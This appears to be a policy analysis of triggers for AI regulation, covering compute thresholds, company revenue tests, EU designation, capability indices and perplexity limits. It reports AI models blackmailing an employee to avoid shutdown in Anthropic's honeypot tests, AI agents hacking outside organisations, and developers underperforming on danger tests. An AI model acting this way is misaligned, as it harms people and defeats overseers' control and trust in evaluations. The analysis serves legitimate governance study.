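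Inspections matter because evidence from one site can expose the others. Rahman wants inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time, since newer methods allow training to continue after a few sites are lost. He also expects investigators to find large chip purchases through financial records, just as they catch bank customers who split their payments. That comparison is persuasive for private companies buying on the open market but less so for a government with its own suppliers.

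### Showing that a developer aimed for the line

Even if the reported figure is accurate, it may be unclear why the developer stopped there. A company that reports 9.7 × 10^25 operations may have stopped to stay under the legal threshold, or because it ran out of good data or needed the chips for something else. Planning documents would be the best evidence that it stopped because of the law, for example if they showed that the company reduced a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations after legal advice. Logs could also suggest this if they showed that training stopped while the model was still improving quickly, and that the chips then sat idle or moved straight to work that the law doesn't count.

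A regulator with figures from many developers could also check whether suspiciously many models fall just under the threshold. Suppose 50 models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. About one should fall within 10 percent below a threshold of 10^25. The odds of finding six there by chance are roughly one in a thousand. This test wouldn't work with public estimates, because an error of a factor of 3 would scatter the models far from the threshold. It needs reports from developers on both sides of the threshold, which the EU could collect through its documentation requests but the American states currently can't.

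Nvidia has openly designed chips to fit a computing limit. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, and each time Nvidia made new versions for the Chinese market.

| Chip | The limit | Nvidia's design | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) and H800 (2023) | Covered chips that combined high processing speed with connections of at least 600 gigabytes per second | Same processing speed for AI training as the A100 and H100, but connections cut to 400 | Dropped the connection test in October 2023 and added one for processing speed relative to chip size |
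| H20 (2024) | The October 2023 limits on processing speed | About a seventh of the H100's processing speed, with faster memory | Required a licence from April 2025, also for chips with similar memory or connection speeds |

Nvidia said publicly in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test for reduced export control, so its motive was clear. The design was legal, and the government responded by rewriting the rule, which took 11 months for the A800 and longer for the H20. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". The H20 restriction didn't last long in that form. By July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured the company it would grant licences.

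The H20 also shows how a limit on one measure can lead a designer to improve another. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed, so a chip that was much slower at training could still be very good at inference.

The Nvidia case shows that a large AI company will design to a numerical limit when enough revenue depends on it. It is weaker evidence about training runs, where staying under a threshold would mostly spare a developer some reporting. A trimmed training run would also be much harder to spot, because customers need a chip's specifications before they buy it, whereas Ritchie found no leading model whose developer had published its training compute. Rahman's study models what an evader could do but documents no actual case. It is not known whether a developer has ever trimmed a training run to stay under a legal threshold, and the planning documents and exact compute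 figures that could answer the question are inside the companies.

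## Adding triggers on the company and powers to name a model

A legislature can make a model's exact compute count matter less by adding other ways for the law to cover the model. It can regulate the company based on revenue or research spending, or let a regulator name a particular model that stayed below the threshold but seems as capable as the models above it. California has a company test, which in practice narrows its law, and the EU can name models.

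### California's revenue test

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with no sales is therefore large if its parent company sells $20 billion of phones a year, or if its owner also controls a car maker with that revenue.

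The California Legislature applies this revenue test only to companies that already meet the compute threshold, so the test exempts some of them from the heavier duties without bringing in any other companies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to address opponents' concerns raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

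The revenue test also leaves out some companies whose models are above the compute threshold. SB 53's penalty clause, like New York's main one, applies only to large developers, so a new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales faces no fine under that clause. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written while the bill was before the legislature, objects that a model isn't safer because a small company trained it. The legislature partly concedes this in the statute's findings, which say that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require another law.

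The essay also criticizes the test for counting all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, and the bill gave each of them a reason to license somebody else's model instead of building one. That distortion is probably small, since the essay predicts that nearly all of these companies will license models anyway because building one is so expensive.

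### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a company test that needs no compute threshold. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Once the law covers a company, the rules can apply to everything the company does at the frontier.

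Proponents of company-based triggers argue that compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. OpenAI's o3-mini, which they think is unlikely to have crossed 10^26 operations, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. The list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than training methods do, and legislators can follow it without technical expertise.

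Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together. It might also have a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, and combining the two could pose a risk that neither poses alone.

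A company test also removes the need to decide when further training makes a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or runs, and report big decisions in between. Whether the company calls its latest version new or updated would then have no legal effect.

One argument for placing triggers on the company compares AI with banking. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one at a time, because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. The banking comparison suits a company that runs its own models and keeps changing them. A model whose parameters anyone can download is more like a drug, since nothing the developer does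 later can alter the copies.

A company well above the spending line would get no legal benefit from most methods of gaming a compute threshold, because it would remain covered even if it distilled, split or trimmed its training runs. The incentive would shift to gaming the company's accounts.

### Ways around a company test

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no clause on affiliates, so a group that spends $2.1 billion could divide the work among three subsidiaries at $700 million each. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with such arrangements, and that so few companies are at the frontier that a split would be obvious. Banking regulators, for example, use common-control tests, and labour law can treat several connected companies as one employer. They are probably right, but adding SB 53's definition of an affiliate would settle the matter without a lawsuit.

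Ownership without control is harder to deal with. If three rich companies each own a third of a laboratory and none of them controls it, SB 53 counts none of their revenue. Partnerships cause a similar problem for a spending test. Two independent companies that each spend $600 million on a shared model both stay below $1 billion, unless the law attributes the project's whole budget to each partner. An investor may also contribute chip time instead of money. A laboratory that receives $800 million of free computing and spends $300 million in cash has, on a literal reading, spent only $300 million.

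Selling through a partner can also reduce the revenue a laboratory records. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $800 million for access to a laboratory's model, and the cloud company passes on half as a licence fee. The laboratory may then record $400 million and fall below SB 53's revenue threshold.

Because SB 53 uses the preceding year's revenue, a laboratory that takes in $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 doesn't count as a large developer until January 2028. It could release models throughout 2027 under the lighter duties. A company just below $500 million could also postpone some sales from December to January, which costs far less than cutting back a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, "plans to spend", would cover a newly funded laboratory in its first year.

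A spending test needs a rule for equipment that lasts several years. If a company buys $3 billion of chips and the law counts the full price in the year of purchase, the company exceeds a $1 billion annual threshold that year but may drop below it afterwards, while the chips are still running. If the law spreads the cost over four years, the chips add $750 million a year and never reach the threshold on their own.

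A company could stay below a spending threshold by relabelling research, as it could under SB 27's cap. A revenue test is little affected by labels because every sale counts. The sample definition of research depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of the work, which an official would have to infer from internal documents. If the company claims tax relief for research, the official could compare its spending figure with the one it gave the tax authority, though the categories won't match exactly. The company-wide audit of computing that Dean and Larsen propose would also help.

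The table applies three tests to five invented companies. AB 1, the bill to rewrite SB 53, would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on research, and would lower the compute threshold to 10^25.

| Company | Large under SB 53? | Covered at $1 billion of research spending? | Large under AB 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratory with a model above 10^26, $2 billion of research spending and no sales | No | Yes | Yes |
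| The same laboratory, controlled by a company with $20 billion in revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Established laboratory with $3 billion in revenue, $2 billion of research spending and no model above 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer with $20 billion in revenue that spends $90 million on one model above 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up that spends $10 million distilling a competitor's model, with a count below 10^25 | No | No | No |

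The spending tests handle the first and third companies much better than SB 53 does. A high spending threshold also avoids David Sacks's objection about start-ups. If a legislature wants to keep compute in the trigger, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering all the frontier activities of any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. Such a developer would then have duties for its smaller models too.

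None of the tests covers the start-up in the last row. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this gap more worrying than evasion. They say that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer.

### The EU's power to name a model

The European Commission could cover the start-up's model by designating it. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic-risk model, regardless of how much compute it used, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

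The Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII to the act. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance company Prighter, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its numbers of business and end users. It calls for an "overall assessment", and the act does not weight the criteria. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which would help it name a small model that works well as an agent.

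Reach is the criterion closest to a fixed threshold. As adopted in 2024, the annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A developer could stay under that number by selling through one software company, which might count as a single business user however many customers it had. Reach is also a poor measure of danger, since a weak but popular model can easily pass 10,000 users.

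The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the alert must include the facts and reasons behind it and name a point of contact at the provider. The Commission may then request documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to act.

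The scientific panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office can refuse. The panel may include information it has gathered itself, but it can get training logs and unpublished test results only if the AI Office or the developer cooperates. It is therefore better suited to spotting a released model with surprising abilities than to finding an unreported training run.

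### Contesting a classification

The Commission has the burden of proof for models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, where it has to find that a model is equivalent to those above. For a model above the threshold, the developer has to show that it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer sends these arguments with its two-week notice to the Commission. Training may not be finished by then, so the developer may have few test results.

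The best argument would probably be that the model is well behind the leading models. A company that trained its model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and outdated methods could point to models that perform far better. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

A developer whose model the European Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. Each request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Stronger competitors might count as a new reason, since they raise the level the model has to match to stay designated. But the developer may have replaced the model by then.

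### Whether anyone has used these powers

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model. The alert route has existed in practice only since 1 June 2026, when the Commission appointed the panel, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview from five weeks later mentions no alert. A successful challenge to the presumption could go unnoticed, because the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models doesn't have to include the arguments developers make.

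The Commission has used its other powers. Its first reported step after enforcement began in August was to ask selected developers, which it didn't name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports. Euronews says the case raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape from testing. Designating a model wouldn't necessarily settle that question, because a provider's duties depend on placing the model on the EU market. A trigger based on the company deals with unreleased models more directly.

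### Discretion and certainty

A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties may still face them, because the Commission can designate a model that performs like the covered ones. The developer would then have given up some capability without avoiding the duties. This possibility deters developers from staying below the threshold only if they expect the Commission to act. Because the Commission gets no notice of models below the threshold, designation may come after release, when anyone who wanted to misuse the model has already had access to it.

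This uncertainty hurts honest developers. A start-up can calculate its compute before training, but it can't know whether officials will later judge its model equivalent to the best ones. It might pay for evaluations it doesn't need, or keep the model out of Europe. SB 53, by contrast, requires California's Department of Technology to consider three things when it recommends changes to the law's definitions: whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. A revenue test does well on all three, at least for companies that publish accounts, while a power to name individual models does badly on the first two.

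Officials can also use such a power unevenly. The Commission could designate an American company's model and leave a similar European one alone, or hold back because it fears a trade dispute. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". The EU's power has more safeguards, since the criteria are in the act, the list of models is public and a developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. But the act doesn't say how much weight each criterion carries, so officials can use the same criteria to justify very different decisions about similar models.

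An agency could instead have the power to change the definition for everyone. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a dynamic definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a rule would treat similar models alike, but developers could plan around it once it was published. The Commission faces the same problem if it announces the test score at which it would designate a model, because developers could aim just below that score. It could instead publish its reasons for each designation and each refusal to designate, which would give developers some guidance without giving them a score to aim for.

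## Writing a trigger based on what a model can do

A capability-based trigger puts a test and a threshold score in the law. This avoids most of the difficulties of counting compute, because only the model's performance matters, regardless of whether it learned from a larger teacher, started from another company's base model or trained on private synthetic data. But someone has to find a test whose scores track how dangerous a model is, and developers will know which score to stay below.

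### What the law has to specify

Suppose a legislature wants to cover any model that can break into a company's network without help. "Hacking ability" is too vague to enforce, so the law needs to specify a test. A set of short tasks, such as finding the flaw in one program, is cheap to run and gives a finely graded score. A simulated network is closer to a real attack because the model has to link dozens of steps, but most models may fail it. Unless testers give credit for each step completed, a failure doesn't show how close the model came.

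The trigger has to allow for luck in the score. Suppose the law covers models that solve at least half of 71 hacking tasks. A model that solves 55 percent of such tasks in the long run still has about a 20 percent chance of solving fewer than half of a given set of 71. If its developer could try three fresh sets and report the lowest score, the chance of avoiding coverage would rise to almost half. The law could count every attempt, or it could cover a model unless its score is clearly below the line. With 71 tasks, a score would have to be under about 38 percent to be clearly below, so the second rule would also cover some models that lack the capability the legislature is worried about. More tasks would narrow the margin. The law also has to specify the inference budget.

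A model's abilities keep changing after the first test, as reinforcement learning and better software around the finished model add to them. A single test before release would miss any later gains. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months.

The hardest choice is whether the law should cover a model before its test result is known. If the law covers a model only after it fails the test, the developer gains by testing late. The law could instead cover every model until a test clears it, but developers would then have to take precautions for some weeks even with harmless models. The break-in at Hugging Face is a strong argument for starting precautions early, because OpenAI's models attacked the company during a test of their hacking ability. Duties that began with the test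 result would have begun too late to cover the attack.

### A specific dangerous ability

Leading developers already use capability-based triggers in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines a High capability level for several kinds of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model.

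OpenAI applied this test to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Because an attacker could train the released version further, the company fine-tuned the model itself to make it as dangerous as it could in biology, chemistry and hacking. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach High. A statute could use the same method by basing its trigger on the most dangerous version that a skilled attacker could make. The weakness is that the developer's own staff must try hard to produce a result their employer doesn't want, and a half-hearted attempt gives a lower score.

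OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. It concluded that the release wouldn't, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned version. This is a reasonable question for a company to ask about one release, but it would make a poor legal trigger. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small advances could add up to a large increase in danger without any of them setting off the trigger.

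"Meaningful help" leaves a lot to judgement, and the American state laws let each developer write its own definition. A legislature that wants the same trigger for everyone will prefer a number, but a score on a fixed test becomes less useful as models approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge: GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4, GPT-4o 88.7 and GPT-4.1 90.2. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93. A trigger of 85 percent, which would have looked remote in 2020, would cover practically every leading model since GPT-4. A trigger of 95 percent would cover no model with a legitimate score, and one of 89 percent would separate GPT-4o from GPT-4.1 over a difference of 1.5 points. Scores on tests of dangerous abilities approach the maximum in the same way.

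A list of dangerous abilities also covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. That is the main reason to consider a general measure.

### The equivalence clause in SB 1047

Early drafts of California's SB 1047 used a general measure of performance without setting a specific score. The spring 2024 text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison would be based on benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

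Tying the comparison to 2024 was clever because the clause would have kept applying to equally capable models as better algorithms reduced the compute they needed. If that compute falls sixfold each year, by 2026 the clause would have covered models trained with only about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. It would probably have covered many of the Claude models that Anthropic says it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

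But in early 2024 no developer had announced a model above 10^26 operations, so nobody could look up the performance that a model had to match. The draft didn't name the benchmarks, and a developer would have had to predict its model's results before training. The clause would also have covered more small companies every year, as the cost of matching a 2024 model fell. In June 2024 legislators removed the clause and added the $100 million cost condition.

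### An index of many benchmarks

The drafters of SB 1047 lacked a common scale for comparing models from different years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, now provides one. Epoch AI calculates it with the method that Ho and colleagues developed, which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77, o1's at 2.28 and GPT-5's at 2.65, with the last two at a high reasoning setting. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 39, 64 and 79 percent.

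In practice, the researchers start from the scores and search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. A model tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one links the two, so an older model tested only on the easy one and a newer model tested only on the hard one can go on the same scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

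The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. There is no maximum, so the index can keep rising as long as people add harder benchmarks. The scores have some connection with practical ability. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by METR, which tests AI models.

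A law could cover every model that scores 150 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whatever its training compute, but drafters would first have to account for changes in the scores. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when new results come in, so a model's score can shift even if its own results haven't changed. The two reference points that set the scale may change as well. A developer could therefore become covered without having done anything. A statute could avoid this by freezing one version of the index, or by setting the trigger at "as capable as GPT-5" instead of a number.

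Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI gives o1-mini 136.6 points, with a 90 percent range from 133.0 to 138.0. The best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so that range covers about four months of progress. The score is much more precise than outside estimates of training compute, which can be wrong by a factor of 3 even when Epoch AI is confident in them.

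The choice of benchmarks affects whose models a trigger covers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Google models showed the opposite pattern. An index with more programming tests would therefore rank Claude models higher. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score, so a law that relied on the public index would miss a model that its developer kept away from testers.

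Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score on its general index even if it is very capable in its own field. A dangerous model, such as one that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else, could therefore stay below a general trigger. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for hacking, with benchmarks that the general one leaves out, and a legislature could set a trigger on each.

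Companies can also build their own versions of the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use and added many unpublished benchmarks. According to a page of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. For example, OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1 on the public index and 149 on Anthropic's, so a trigger set at 148 would cover o3 only if the law named Anthropic's index.

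### Pachocki's case for perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring AI progress by how well models predict, which requires no benchmark tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pre-training and that the techniques developers apply afterwards mostly harness it. He concludes that anyone who wants to follow AI progress should track this measure, and that developers should share the figure.

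The figure is the average loss on text that the model hasn't seen:

loss per token = −(1/N) × Σ log q(token)

Here N is the number of tokens and q is the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to this loss, so Pachocki's "log-perplexity" is the same number as the pre-training loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model assigned the correct token a geometric average probability of about 41 percent. At a loss of 0.70, that average is about 50 percent.

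OpenAI published the loss of its own models for the first time. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, starting with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and that developers may not be testing for them. A trigger on perplexity might cover abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a trigger on specific dangerous abilities can't do.

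He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He doesn't propose a level for the first limit or a starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

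These are voluntary limits on development, but a legislature could use the same number to decide which models a law covers. That would change the incentives a good deal, because a developer that gamed the number would mostly escape reporting and testing, rather than get to build a model it otherwise couldn't.

A limit could take effect soon. The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

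The curve deserves some caution because it covers 13 models, all of which OpenAI measured on a small sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and explained why he would not rely on loss alone. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), sets out three drawbacks he finds in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement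 learning, which could be more dangerous.

His evidence for the first drawback compares the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is about a year of progress at the frontier. A trigger that applied to models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the much more capable o3. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, which have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

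Mowshowitz makes a similar point using OpenAI's chart, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though they were released almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in that time, but a regulator watching only the loss would have seen hardly any progress.

Kaplan's third drawback is a prediction, since no laboratory has yet worked under such a limit. It is plausible, because reinforcement learning would be the obvious way to keep improving a model whose pre-training had to stop. Models trained this way sometimes reach their goals in ways nobody intended. Anthropic also points out that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods (reported in Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The drawback matters less for a trigger that only requires reporting, since few companies would redesign their training to avoid that.

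Pachocki's proposal still stands as he worded it, because he also wanted limits based on "other measurements" and named advances outside pre-training as one of its weaknesses. The two scientists disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Why to measure per byte

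Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and the loss per token depends on the split. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 250,000 tokens. Its total loss is 0.90 × 250,000 = 225,000. Now suppose another developer's tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, cuts the same text into 30 percent more tokens, or 325,000. If that developer's model predicts the text as a whole equally well, the total is still 225,000, and the loss per token is

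225,000 / 325,000 = 0.69

So a model no better than GPT-4 would appear to have reached the range in which Pachocki expects transformative new abilities.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees answered that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right that it isn't hard, since dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, removes the effect. If the text in the example is a million bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.225 per byte.

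A developer trying to avoid a trigger would instead use fewer, longer tokens. Cutting the number of tokens by 20 percent raises the loss per token from 0.76 to 0.95, which makes the model look weaker than GPT-4. A law that based its trigger on loss per token would encourage developers to do this.

Measuring loss per byte leaves other ways to manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test. An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version would be harder to see. If a model gave a probability of e^−100 to some rare symbol that makes up one token in a thousand, its average loss would rise by about 0.1, for example from 0.68 to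 0.78.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. They concede that some cases may be unclear. For instance, a developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which might worsen its ordinary loss. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman considers perplexity very easy to game, while Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

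A shared test would make comparisons easier. Kaplan's and Pachocki's curves use each company's own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble one dataset for all developers. If the dataset leaked, developers would have little reason to train on it, because doing so would lower their model's loss and bring it closer to the trigger.

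### How much a model improves at a fixed perplexity

Kaplan's pairs show that models with equal loss can differ a great deal, but not how fast the gap grows. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that rate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. It covers 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each one's base model, adjusted for its tokeniser, and fitted an equation that predicts a reasoning model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss.

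Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models of the period gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at equal loss was 52 percent as fast, with a 95 percent range from 35 to 75 percent. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code. That partly answers another criticism of OpenAI's chart, that recent models look better on it because developers now train them on more code.

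If the estimate holds for leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly under a limit, when companies would put all their effort into post-training and inference. Progress at a fixed perplexity might then be faster than in his data. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could probably build still more capable models despite the limit. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could extend, but they would prefer limits that also stop companies from accumulating better algorithms to use once the limit is lifted.

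A trigger at a fixed perplexity would therefore need regular revision, much like a compute threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year at fixed training compute, while the frontier gains 0.55 units a year. The first rate is 55 percent of the second, practically the same as Ivanov's figure. In principle, a perplexity trigger should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because perplexity reflects improvements in pre-training methods and compute doesn't. But the true value behind the 0.3 estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the two studies can't show whether it does.

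### Capability or compute

| Trigger | When the developer can know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Better methods, distillation, heavy inference |
| Perplexity | During pre-training | Reinforcement learning, heavy inference |
| General index | After post-training and enough benchmarks | Narrow dangerous skills |
| Specific dangerous ability | After post-training and a serious attempt to bring the ability out | Dangers that nobody listed |

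Of these triggers, one based on a specific dangerous ability is closest to the harm that legislators worry about. It is also the last that can be checked, so a company planning a training run can't tell which duties it will have. The law would have to accept forecasts, and a developer could choose one that puts its model below the trigger.

The cost of testing varies widely, despite the general complaint that it is expensive. Measuring the loss of a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which one A100 chip running at its rated speed could do in less than a day. At AISI's prices, a set of 71 hacking tasks costs a few thousand dollars. But finding out whether a model helps novices in a biology laboratory takes people, supervision and weeks of work. A start-up could afford the cheap tests, so a law could require many developers to run them,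 and require the expensive tests only for models that do well on the cheap ones.

Ensuring that developers test honestly is a bigger problem than the cost of testing. A developer that under-reports its compute leaves chip records and training logs that contradict the report, but one that tests its model with poor prompts and weak software may leave no such evidence, because a low score looks the same whether the model can't do the task or the developer didn't try hard. Perplexity is less vulnerable to this because measuring it involves no prompting or choice of tools, but an outsider can measure it reliably only if the company hands over the pre-trained model.

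All this supports the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler recommend, though perplexity could serve as the first filter alongside compute. A highly capable model that the filter missed would still go untested, so the law also needs another way to cover such models.

The EU's power to designate individual models provides a trigger based on capability. Outsiders can't independently measure the compute used in a training run, but they can run many capability tests on a product they can buy, and the results could justify a designation. This would work reasonably well for a model the company runs on its own servers, because the company can still add safeguards or withdraw access. It would come too late for a model people have already downloaded, because the company can't change or withdraw their copies.

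## Judging whether a test score reflects safety

A law can use a test score as a safety requirement or as a danger trigger. A safety requirement sets a minimum, for instance that a model must refuse 95 percent of dangerous requests, so the developer wants a high score. A danger trigger covers models that score above a set level on, say, a hacking test, so the developer wants a low score. A developer can, without filing a false report, raise a safety score by training the model on the test or lower a danger score by making little effort to bring out what the model can do.

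Most of the evidence that developers optimise scores comes from tests of general ability, where a good result helps sell the product. The best evidence on safety tests comes from experiments Anthropic ran on its own models.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some did serious harm to reach their goals. In one scenario, a model learns from a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail him. Researchers call this kind of scenario a honeypot.

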